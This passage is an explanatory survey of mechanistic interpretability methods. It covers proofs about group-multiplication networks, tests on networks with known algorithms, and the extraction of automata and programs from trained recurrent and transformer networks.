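Researchers have also used compact proofs in a dispute about a more general task. A group is a set whose members can be combined, where combining any two gives another member, one member changes nothing, every member can be undone by some member, and bracketing doesn't affect the result of a longer combination. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. The six ways of putting an equilateral triangle back into its own outline also form a group, combined by doing one after the other: leaving it alone, rotating it by 120 or 240 degrees, and flipping it over any of three axes. These are also the six possible rearrangements of its three corners.

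The disputed networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and so 14,400 ordered pairs of them. Given two rearrangements, a and b, the network has to output the one that has the same effect as b followed by a.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks with representation theory. A representation assigns each member of a group a matrix, a square table of numbers that moves points in space. Multiplying the matrices of two members must give the matrix of the member they combine to make. For the triangle, the 2×2 matrices that rotate and reflect the plane form a representation. A simpler one uses +1 for leaving the triangle alone or rotating it, and −1 for flipping it. Both are irreducible, meaning they can't be split into smaller representations.

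A matrix's character is the sum of the numbers on its main diagonal. For the triangle's 2×2 matrices, the character is 2 for leaving the triangle alone, 0 for a flip and −1 for a rotation. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network stores matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by multiplying the product by the inverse of c's matrix and taking the character of the result. In the triangle example, the right answer would score 2, because the inverse cancels the product and leaves the triangle alone. Any other answer would score 0 or −1. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the character is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

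Their main network for five objects used two representations, one of them with 4×4 matrices. The predicted characters accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and removing the rest did not hurt its performance. They also recovered the matrices for the combined rearrangement from the hidden units almost perfectly. Removing the 4×4 part of that information raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. But they didn't fully explain how the hidden units multiply matrices.

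Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, apart from the +1 and −1 case. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. One subgroup of the triangle's group contains only two rearrangements, leaving the triangle alone and flipping it so that corner 3 stays in place. Following each with a rotation that takes corner 3 to place 1 gives a coset, which consists of the two rearrangements that send corner 3 to place 1. The six rearrangements fall into three such cosets, according to where corner 3 goes.

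A hidden unit can use cosets to test whether corner 1 ends up in place 3. Rearrangement b moves corner 1 to place 1, 2 or 3, and the unit receives −2, 0 or 2 respectively. Rearrangement a then moves the corner in place 1, 2 or 3 to place 3, and the unit receives 2, 0 or −2 respectively. The sum is zero only if corner 1 ends up in place 3. The unit also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed to detect those cases. With enough units like these, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

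Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on rearrangements of five or six objects. In more than 99% of the hidden units, the inputs varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and in most units they hardly varied within a coset. When the researchers reversed the sign of one of each unit's two inputs in the five-object networks, accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both signs left it at 100%, as expected if the units depend on the two inputs cancelling.

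They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits a procedure based on cosets equally well. In the triangle example, a possible answer puts three corners in the right place if it is correct, one if it is off by a flip and none if it is off by a rotation. These counts are always one more than the corresponding characters, 2, 0 and −1, so counting shared cosets and calculating characters rank the answers in the same order.

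In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both explanations correctly describe individual units but leave out how the units work together. The coset explanation doesn't specify which numbers the network uses. Many different sets of numbers would cancel in the right cases, but some of them would leave the sums for other cases too close to zero.

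Their own explanation takes the numbers from a ρ-set, a set of arrows that the matrices of a representation (usually written ρ) only swap with each other. For the triangle, these could be the arrows from its centre to its corners. Measured along one side, the corners are at −0.87, 0 and 0.87, which are the −2, 0 and 2 of the coset example scaled down. The network has nine units, one for each combination of a corner and a place, and they all measure along the same direction. A unit is active only when its corner doesn't end up in its place, so its output weights lower the scores of answers that would put the corner there and raise the others. This gives the right answer a score of 1.73 and the best wrong answer 0.43, whatever a and b are.

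This also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learned one representation with 4×4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five arrows for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so the network needs at least 25 units for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

Wu and colleagues turned the explanation into a verifier with four steps:

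1. Build an idealised copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised copy. Since the lead is the same for every pair, one run is enough.
3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the copy's in a way that reduces this lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

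They applied it to 100 networks trained on five objects and wrote another verifier for the coset explanation.

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The ρ-set verifier averaged 50.4% because it guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the explanation. In some, the units didn't all measure along the same direction, and in others, some combinations of arrows were missing. Excluding these networks raised the average to 91.7%. The proofs therefore revealed gaps in the explanation that the researchers hadn't noticed.

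The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence against the coset explanation than it looks, because researchers have to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a verifier, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that couldn't fit the coset explanation, and the results went in the same direction, so those interventions don't give the explanation much support. The ρ-set explanation seems the best of the three for the networks it fits, and it keeps the main observation from each of the other two.

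### What a bound certifies

A guaranteed accuracy of 95% means that the network answers at least 95% of all inputs correctly. It doesn't mean that the explanation used in the proof is the only one possible, or that the network follows the steps in that explanation. Running the network on every input, for example, proves its exact accuracy without explaining how it works.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as measuring both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. A short proof with a tight bound is good evidence for an explanation, because a wrong explanation would rarely allow one. In Wu and colleagues' verifier, the idealised copy has the same units as the real network, so a tight bound also suggests that the units do roughly what the explanation claims.

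Other proofs might not identify which procedure the network uses. If a verifier for the geometry network showed only that D always ends up close to C + (B−A), it would certify the same accuracy for a network that computes B + (C−A), so researchers would still need interchange tests to distinguish the two procedures. An accuracy bound also doesn't measure whether an explanation predicts the network's mistakes, although a procedure that matches the network should make the same ones.

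### Guarantees for larger networks

Gross, Yip, Wu and their colleagues wrote their proofs by hand, for single-layer networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes this manual work as the main obstacle for larger networks. It proposes basing proofs on a sparse crosscoder, a separately trained network that describes another network's activations with a few active features, which people can often label. In crosscoders trained with an extra penalty, keeping only the strongest feature for each unit and input preserved a significant share of the original network's performance. This could simplify proofs, though the result is experimental and not a guarantee.

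Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a different kind of statement about language models. They study sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features, and transcoders, which use such features to imitate the output of a layer's hidden units. Researchers often base explanations on these features, so the explanations are only as good as the reconstruction or imitation.

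The researchers first reworded sentences and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. With GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, only about 8 or 9 of the 20 remained in the worst layer after one word was replaced with a synonym, and about 2 remained after a language model rephrased the sentence. With GPT-2's transcoders, 16 or 17 remained after the one-word replacement.

Ladner and Althoff's guarantee covers one layer and the neighbourhood of one sentence. For any activations in a given region, each number in the stand-in's output differs from the original by at most a certain amount. Ideally, this region would contain all the activations that rewording the sentence could produce. But existing verifiers can't follow a whole region of inputs through an entire language model, so they built the region from sampled activations at each layer. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover rewordings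 whose activations fall outside it.

For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, researchers typically proved an error limit below 1, which is about as much as rewording can change the model's own activations. The limits were much larger in later layers. The researchers also found specific activations in those layers with larger errors, so loose proofs don't fully explain the increase. Training the layer 6 autoencoder to be easier to verify reduced the limit by about 90%, but only 2 or 3 of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive rewording.

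Some of that instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of the cases where one word was replaced with a synonym. A faithful stand-in should change its features when the model's computation changes.

The limits in the paper apply to particular stand-ins and could improve with better training, so they don't prove that mechanistic interpretability must fail, despite the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted mappings is closer to a general limit.

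Ladner and Althoff hope to extend their guarantees to a whole language model by linking the layers. Each layer's certified region would have to contain every output the previous layer could produce. For the layer 6 autoencoder in GPT-2, the current region is about five times too small. Enlarging it would make the guarantee harder to prove and could also require larger regions in later layers.

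## Trying the methods on networks whose algorithm is known

When explanations of a trained network disagree, as they did for the networks that combine rearrangements, researchers have no known algorithm to check them against. But they can try their methods on a network whose algorithm they already know. For example, the hand-built triangle network runs three edge tests, so a method that finds only two is wrong. On a trained network, the same result might mean that the network uses only two.

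### Where known answers come from

The most direct way to get a network whose algorithm is known is to compile it from a program. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns programs written in RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP is a small language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can carry out. No training takes place, so the program accounts for all the weights.

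The test networks in InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, are closer to ordinary networks. The researchers specify a circuit and train a network to follow it. One way to do this is to adjust the weights whenever an interchange swap doesn't have the effect it would have in the specified algorithm.

Researchers can also invent a rule, train an ordinary network on examples of it, and challenge others to work out the rule from the weights. As with the geometry network, the researchers know the rule but not the algorithm the network learned, so someone who fails to find the rule may still have found the algorithm.

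For geometry, a researcher could build two small networks by hand, one that adds B−A to C and another that adds C−A to B. If an interchange test couldn't distinguish them, its result on the trained network would be weak evidence of which algorithm that network uses.

### How often a score prefers the worse circuit

Programs that search for circuits usually choose between candidates by their faithfulness scores, which depend on replacing the signals from outside the circuit. Geng and colleagues tested whether such a score can be used to identify the better of two circuits of the same size.

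They used 14 tasks. Ten came from InterpBench, with known circuits of 72 to 587 connections. The other four came from language models in which earlier researchers had identified circuits.

| Task | What the model has to give | Size of the published circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | The other of two names in a sentence | 963 connections |
| Greater-than | A year ending later than the starting year | 235 connections |
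| Docstring | The next part of a Python function's documentation | 24 connections |
| Acronym | The letters of an acronym | 8 attention heads |

Geng and colleagues call these 14 the reference circuits. They made rivals by removing some of a reference circuit's components and adding the same number from outside it. Some rivals differed in one component, others in as many as 75%. The researchers scored each circuit on 100 prompts by comparing its probabilities for the possible answers with the full model's. They also counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, including when the model was wrong. (For greater-than, they counted valid year endings instead.) The score "misranks" a pair if it ranks the circuit that does worse on this second check above the other.

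When the researchers replaced outside signals with activations from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of rival circuits in the language models, and 0.7% to 16.3% in InterpBench. Replacing the signals with zeros often caused many more errors. On the greater-than task, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs, about as many as random guessing would. On one InterpBench task, it ranked the wrong circuit higher in about 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one. In those cases, the higher-ranked circuit agreed with the full network 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit.

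The researchers then ran four search programs, which produced 1,680 circuits. They compared pairs of circuits from the same program on the same task, using activations from other prompts as replacements. The score misranked 13% to 24% of these pairs in the language models and 2.5% to 16% in InterpBench. Two other scoring formulas did about as badly in the language models.

Most of these mistakes were small. In the language models, the circuit with the better score was on average only 0.9 to 2 percentage points worse, and in InterpBench less than 0.4. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is a single prompt, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. But about one in nine of the misranked pairs of edited circuits in the language models differed by at least five points.

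Geng and colleagues attribute these misrankings to the replacement. Components inside the circuit still receive signals from outside it, and the replacement makes those signals unusual. A circuit that works well with unusual signals can then rank above one that better reproduces what the full model does. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original outside signals. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals they could restore to reverse the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

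This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the problem. But the search could try up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so it might also reverse some correct rankings. The reversal rate would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for pairs that the score had ranked correctly.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the study also doesn't measure how often a false explanation gets the better score, because its second check compares only answers.

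### More than one right answer

A search program can also find circuits that reproduce the network better than the known circuit does. EAP-IG, one of the four search programs, uses the slope of the output to estimate how much each connection matters. In all ten InterpBench tasks, its circuits agreed with the full network at least as often, on average, as the known circuit of the same size. On one task, the known circuit agreed 97.8% of the time and the EAP-IG circuits agreed 100% of the time.

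The known circuit's size also depends on how researchers write it down. InterpBench lists components, but Geng and colleagues needed connections. For one task, the listed graph translates directly into 30 connections, but they had to keep 587 to reproduce what the listed components do. If a test counted how many connections a method got right, the method's score would be very different for the two versions.

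Experiments by Méloux and colleagues suggest that this problem is general. They call two explanations incompatible if both cover the same behaviour at the same level of detail but give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. In their XOR network, incompatible explanations passed every test.

A smaller, hand-built network shows how this can happen. It computes the XOR of inputs a and b with two hidden units, and its output is the first unit minus twice the second.

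| Inputs | First unit: a+b | Second unit: a+b−1, or 0 if negative | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One interpretation is that the first unit computes OR (any value above 0 means true), the second computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". Another is that the first unit computes XOR, with 1 meaning true and both 0 and 2 meaning false, and the output copies it. Both interpretations give the right values for all four inputs.

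An interchange swap can distinguish the OR interpretation from the XOR interpretation. Suppose a researcher runs the network on (0, 0) but replaces the first unit's value with 2, its value in a run on (1, 1). The output becomes 2, which counts as true if the cut-off is 0.5. The OR interpretation predicts this result. Under the XOR interpretation, the swap shouldn't change the output, because XOR is false for both pairs of inputs.

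Swaps can't distinguish the OR interpretation from one in which the first unit computes "neither a nor b" and the output is true when both units are false. This hardly matters, because the two interpretations differ only in which values they label "true". Méloux and colleagues' result is more serious because swaps also couldn't distinguish their two candidate algorithms, which the researchers consider incompatible.

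They discuss several responses. Researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the network, adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. For known-answer tests, the first option seems the most practical. A method should get credit for an explanation that predicts the effects of interventions, even if the explanation doesn't match the circuit the builders intended.

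### A hidden rule on a grid

In February 2023, the AI researcher Stephen Casper published two trained networks and challenged others to find the rules behind them. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper explains that he wanted problems the solvers hadn't picked themselves, because he thought the field relied too much on convenient examples.

One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. The hidden rule put an image in class 1 if it was very similar to or very different from one reference image, and in class 0 otherwise. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, found the rule, and Casper confirmed it. The network had detectors for the reference image and "anti-detectors" for its opposite. Casper counts this as a clear success for mechanistic interpretability. However, he had published the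 reference image as a hint, and another person found the rule without looking inside the network.

The other network was a one-layer transformer that coloured the cells of a 113×113 grid black or white. It received a row number x and a column number y, both from 0 to 112. The hidden rule was deliberately awkward:

1. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after dividing by 8, and subtract 5.
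2. If x² is less than 200√y, add 3.
3. If y² is less than 600√x, subtract 2.
4. If the total is now below −3 and x + y is less than 133, add 5.5.
5. Colour the cell white if the total is at least 0, and black otherwise.

In row 40, for example, x^1.5 rounds down to 252, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the total starts at −1. At column 64, x² and 200√y are both 1,600, so nothing is added and the cell is black. At column 65, 200√y is slightly larger, so the total rises to 2 and the cell is white. The row is black up to column 64 and white from column 65. Other rows have a single colour or change colour twice.

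The transformer trained on half of the cells. It coloured 98.6% of the grid correctly, including about 97% of the cells it hadn't seen. Its mistakes were all near the curved boundaries that the second and third steps create.

In a follow-up under the same title, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that the transformer had memorised the picture in a compressed form. They first fixed each attention head's pattern at its average, and the network still gave its usual answer for 92.9% of cells. With attention fixed, the activations after the attention layer are a vector for the row plus a vector for the column. Using PCA, they found two directions that separated most of the black cells from the white ones.

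Each direction works as a filter. Every row and column has a stored number, and a cell passes the filter if its row's number and its column's number add up to more than a threshold. The network colours a cell white if it passes both filters, and the hidden units do little more than combine the two results. This explanation matched the fixed-attention network on 97.9% of cells and the original network on 91.5%.

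Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also used causal scrubbing on the original network. They replaced activations in every way that their explanation allowed, and the network kept about 94% of its performance. (Their write-up is inconsistent about whether this means agreement with the network's usual answers or with the hidden rule.)

"Memorised" here means that the network stored numbers for each row and column, rather than a colour for each cell. The two filters need four lists of 113 numbers, or 452 numbers for 12,769 cells. The network could learn the numbers for each row and column from about 56 training cells, and those numbers also determine the colours of the unseen cells.

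Rick Goldstein, who spent several weeks on the same network, thinks its algorithm is neater. *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (Goldstein, 2023) proposes that the network stores the columns at which each row changes colour and compares them with the column number. The stored value for row 40 would be 64.5. Subtracting it from the column number gives a negative result up to column 64 and a positive one from column 65.

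His evidence includes a test in which four of the 1,024 hidden units, with everything else removed, reproduced 98.7% of the network's answers. Each unit has a recognisable function, such as making the right-hand part of certain rows white, though he chose those four deliberately. He also found that attention matters more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought. Letting two of the eight heads work normally, while holding the other six fixed, raised agreement with the original network from 92.9% to 98.9%.

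Finally, Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it followed his proposed method, and it coloured every cell correctly. This shows that a transformer can use the method, but not that the trained one does. He had to add an unplanned distinction between kinds of colour change. A linear probe after the attention layer predicted 85.2% of the trained network's answers but only 75.5% of the hand-built one's. The figure rose to 84.0% for a revised version of the hand-built network, but Goldstein was still slightly less confident in his explanation than before.

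The two explanations are similar, because in both the network combines a stored number for the row with one for the column and checks the result against a threshold. This is the same as comparing the column with a cut-off if the stored column numbers rise steadily from left to right, but more like memorising a picture if they vary irregularly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn noticed that in one filter, low-numbered columns tended to favour black and high-numbered ones white. Goldstein found similar trends, but they were less smooth than he had hoped. The trained network therefore seems to fall between the two cases, with stored numbers that roughly follow column order.

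This would also explain the mistakes near the curves, as Goldstein suggests. If the column numbers don't rise evenly, the colour changes a few cells too early or too late. Casper wondered why the network still learned the irregular stripes so well. A plausible answer under either explanation is that the network can store the stripes row by row, because they come from the remainder in the first step, which depends only on the row.

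Neither explanation contains the square roots or the remainder. Casper concludes that networks may often interpolate between examples instead of learning a program, and that even an excellent understanding of a network may teach us little about the subject it was trained on. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn reply that they set out to explain the network and succeeded. For judging the methods, their reply seems right, because a researcher can't recover a rule that the network never learned. Casper's broader conclusion is harder to support with one small network and an arbitrary rule. Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, learned a compact solution to modular addition.

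Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's explanation did well on causal scrubbing, but Goldstein could still propose one that accounts for more detail, so a good result on that test doesn't rule out a fuller explanation.

### A puzzle network with whole-number weights

The trading firm Jane Street built a network by hand and published all its weights as a puzzle. The network took in text and almost always output 0. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle.

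Alex saw that all the weights were whole numbers, so a person must have chosen them. He started from the end. The last two layers compared 16 values with 16 stored numbers. For a value v and a stored number x, they computed

ReLU(v−x+1) − 2ReLU(v−x) + ReLU(v−x−1)

This equals 1 if v is x and 0 if v is any other whole number. The network gave a nonzero output only if all 16 values matched, so Alex had to find out how the earlier layers produced those values.

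He tried to turn the network into a system of equations that a computer could solve. Many units only passed a number on to the next layer. He merged units like these, which cut the problem from about 2 million units to 75,000, but the solvers still couldn't finish.

Alex then reasoned that a puzzle designer would choose a function that is hard to run backwards, such as a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled code of fixed length. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, which also suggested a hash. He fed text to the network, compared its second-to-last layer with the results of several common hash functions, and found that MD5 matched. The designers had deliberately used an easy text, two English words, and Alex found it by trying combinations from a large word list.

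He got the decisive clue by guessing what the designer had in mind and checking the guess against the network's behaviour. Guessing the designer's intent would help less with a trained network, since nobody designed its algorithm.

Alex also found that the network didn't compute MD5 correctly for texts longer than 32 characters. He matched its units to the variables in MD5 and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the length of a long text incorrectly. Jane Street had built the network but didn't know about the bug, so it would have judged a method fully correct for identifying the algorithm as plain MD5.

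### Built networks and trained ones

A method that works on networks like these might still fail on ordinary ones. Jane Street's network has whole-number weights and thousands of units that only pass numbers along. Nanda and colleagues found leftovers from memorising in their transformer for much of its training, whereas a compiled network has none.

Geng and colleagues' results give some idea of how much this matters. The table shows how often the score misranked pairs of circuits from the search programs.

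| Replacement for outside signals | InterpBench | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Averages | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The two groups of networks also differ in their tasks and candidate circuits, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a researcher who tested the score only on InterpBench would have expected far fewer mistakes than it made on the language models.

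Published circuits from language models are more realistic, but they are less reliable as answer keys. The docstring circuit agreed with its model on only 34% of the test prompts, and three of the four search programs found circuits that did better on average.

Networks built to use a known algorithm are most useful for finding faults in a method. Failure on one is strong evidence against the method, because an ordinary network is unlikely to be easier, though success is only weak evidence that the method will work elsewhere. A commenter on Casper's retrospective argues that small problems take few resources and let researchers work on one difficulty at a time, and that researchers can always discard solutions that don't scale. Casper replies that reliance on toy problems is part of why the field has been relatively unproductive.

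Researchers can also start with a known algorithm and then let training change it. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) did this with a network that recognises textures, such as fabric or stone, in images. They set its starting weights so that it exactly carried out the scattering transform. This procedure passes small wave-shaped filters over the image to pick out detail at different scales and angles. It takes the size of each response, may filter the results again, and averages them over an area. A final layer uses these averages to classify the texture.

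The researchers then trained all the weights on real images, with a penalty on the squared distance between the new weights and the starting ones. The filters still looked like waves after training. When training images were very scarce, the network was more accurate than the alternatives, which included the same network started from random weights and the unchanged scattering transform. With more images, another network based on scattering was more accurate on the dataset that least resembled textures.

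Zhang and colleagues claim only that the trained network "roughly retains" its original interpretation. Even that needs checking, because networks with similar weights can use different algorithms. If training changed the 2.5 that the triangle network subtracts to 1.9, the network would accept points that pass only two of the three tests. Multiplying one edge test's weights by ten would change the weights much more without altering any answers.

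Zhang and colleagues wanted a network that was accurate and easy to interpret. They did not use it to test recovery methods, but it could work well for that. Researchers could loosen the penalty in steps and run interchange tests after each one to see how far training can move a network from its starting algorithm before the methods stop giving the right answer.

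## Turning a trained network into a runnable program

Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers have also done the reverse, turning trained weights into code that can run in the network's place. Code is easier to check than a description in words because anyone can run the code and the network on the same new inputs and count how often their outputs differ.

### Finite automata from recurrent networks

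Researchers began extracting finite automata from recurrent networks in the 1990s. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each symbol it reads. An automaton that checks whether a text contains an even number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at every 1. The state of a recurrent network is a vector of continuous numbers, so researchers must decide which vectors count as the same state. One early method divided the range of each number into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per number, a state of 50 numbers gives about 10^15 combinations.

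Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the L* algorithm without choosing the division in advance. L* builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a given string, which they answered by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings. If it doesn't, the answer must include a string on which they differ.

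Nobody can answer the second query exactly, so the researchers built a rougher automaton by grouping the network's state vectors and compared it with the one L* proposed. When the two disagreed about a string, the researchers ran the network on that string. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* used the string to correct it. If the rougher one was wrong, the researchers split one of its groups and continued.

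Extracting automata from trained networks worked well on simple languages. In one experiment, researchers trained nine networks on random languages that each needed a ten-state automaton. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and on average they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of strings, even for strings of 1,000 symbols.

The search for disagreements also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the search revealed that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds. The researchers never obtained a good automaton for this network. One with 134 states did little better than chance on the training examples, probably because the network had learned something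 much more complicated than the intended rule.

Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement between the two automata doesn't guarantee that either matches the network. The method also can't distinguish networks that compute the same function in different ways, because L* always produces the smallest automaton that fits, and each language has only one smallest automaton, apart from the names of its states. For the thirty networks that tracked whether the number of ones was odd or even, a successful extraction would give the same two-state machine, although the number of hidden units that carried the answer varied from two to four.

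### From hidden states to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, used more of the network's internal structure. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), automatically turns a recurrent network into Python code in five steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest one that gets every test answer right.
2. Simplify its weights. A network can store the same information in many coordinate systems, so MIPS switches to one in which the numbers in the state affect each other as little as possible. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
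3. Convert the state vectors into whole numbers or bits. On many tasks, the vectors form tight clusters. An "integer autoencoder" finds the spacing between them and numbers them. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5 apart, so they become 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Find a formula. Each step of the network is now a table that gives a new state for each old state and input. Symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas, looks for a short one that reproduces the table.
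5. Put the formulas into a Python loop that reads the input one item at a time.

For a network that adds binary numbers, the state vectors formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. In the extracted program, one bit is the digit to write down and the other is the carry. At each position, the program adds the two input digits and the carry. It writes 1 if the total is odd and carries 1 if the total is more than 1. To add 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, it starts from the right with 1 + 1, writes 0 and carries 1. Then 1 + 0 + 1 gives another 0 and another carry, which becomes the leading 1 of 100, or 4. This is the method people use, and MIPS extracted it without drawing on any human-written code.

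The simplification step can change the program considerably. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has read, MIPS without this step produced a program with five variables, which started at values such as 198 and 483 and mixed with each other in every round. With this step, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs compute the same function, so the readable version depends partly on the coordinates MIPS chose for describing the network.

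MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks, as examples of inputs and outputs, to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model current in January 2024. It had three attempts at each task and solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11. This comparison is weak evidence about later language models.

The success rate also reflects favourable conditions. Michaud and colleagues left out any task on which they couldn't train a network to 100% accuracy, and they chose small networks to make extraction easier. They counted a task as solved if the program always gave the right answer, not if it matched the network. If a network made mistakes, a program that matched it exactly would fail this test.

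Some failures came from noise, which put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. Others occurred because the network stored information in continuous values, as probably happened when the task was to find the most common number so far. MIPS extracted addition modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8.

For the binary adder, the researchers used Dafny, a tool for machine-checked proofs, to show that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers. The proof does not cover the network. The program and the network were both right on every test input, but the network could still fail on much longer numbers if small errors accumulated in its state.

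### Programs from transformers

A transformer has no single running state to convert into a table. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrites each network as a program in a version of RASP, the language that Tracr compiles.

Researchers first separate the kinds of information that a transformer adds together in one vector. For each attention head in the first layer, for example, one variable records which tokens the head collected and another records which positions. Later heads can collect any of these variables again, so the number of lines in the program grows extremely fast. A network with four layers and four heads per layer became a program of 16,201,616 lines. This rewriting is exact only if the network works equally well when a fixed scaling replaces layer normalisation, a step that rescales each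 vector according to its spread.

The researchers then remove every part of the program that has little effect on the output and replace the remaining tables of weights with simple operations where they can. For a network that finds the most common letter in a text, this reduced the program from 16 million lines to three, which count the letters and output the one with the highest count. A much smaller network for the same task gave an equivalent program.

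Another program copies a list in which no item appears twice. It first labels every item with the item before it. To continue the copy, it finds the item whose label matches the last item written. In the list "d, a, c", the item "a" is labelled "d", so the program writes "a" after "d". Researchers had already predicted that transformers would copy this way.

Huang and colleagues considered a decompilation successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program gave the same answers as the network at every position that counted in training. They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and compared the programs with the networks on inputs of up to 150.

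| Tasks | Networks that handled longer inputs | Successful decompilations among these | Successful decompilations among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 of 17 | 9 | 0 |

(The table counts tasks, with the network that did best on longer inputs for each.)

The researchers see this as evidence that transformers generalise to longer inputs when they have learned a short program. The pattern supports that idea, but a network that can't be decompiled may still have learned a short program. Decompilation may fail because the network depends on layer normalisation, as the network for brackets nested up to three deep seems to, or because its hidden units are hard to separate. In addition, some networks that failed on longer inputs could be decompiled when the comparison covered only the lengths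 used in training.

A threshold of 90% is also fairly loose. If a network gets 95% of inputs right, a perfect program for the task agrees with it on at least 95% of inputs, however the network computes its answers. Huang and colleagues' programs have more support than agreement alone, because they come from the network's own weights and keep its internal variables. But an overall agreement score doesn't show whether the programs reproduce the network's mistakes.

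Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) made extraction easier in *Weights to Code* by changing the network. In their Discrete Transformer, each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small group of hidden units usually combines just two numbers. Early in training, the network can mix several inputs, but training gradually forces it to select one. After training, they test whether each head always reads from a fixed distance back or selects the largest or smallest recent value, and they apply symbolic regression to the hidden units.

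Of the programs extracted for 24 tasks with whole-number answers, mostly from the MIPS benchmark, 20 scored 100% after rounding. The worst, for motion in a magnetic field, scored 2%. The method also produced accurate programs for five continuous-valued tasks that MIPS can't handle, such as a moving average.

One program determines whether exactly one of two bits, x and y, is 1. Zhang and colleagues simplify it to x + y − 2xy, which is exactly right. But the extracted code subtracts 0.41 from each bit, multiplies the results, and combines the product with the original bits. With the printed coefficients, this equals about 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01. The extracted code is closer than the simplified formula to the intermediate quantities the network computes.

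The network's design also affects which program researchers recover. The Discrete Transformer normally finds the larger of two numbers by using its hidden units to compute a difference. Without those units, it learned to pick out the larger number with attention instead. A program recovered from a specially designed network therefore may not describe how an ordinary transformer does the same task.

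### A pattern found by an AI agent

AI agents can also help search for an algorithm. In an informal experiment, a researcher trained a small network to calculate the value of a cubic polynomial from x and two coefficients, one of which, a, multiplies x². After studying plots of the network's activations without much success, the researcher gave the data to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked it to look for patterns.

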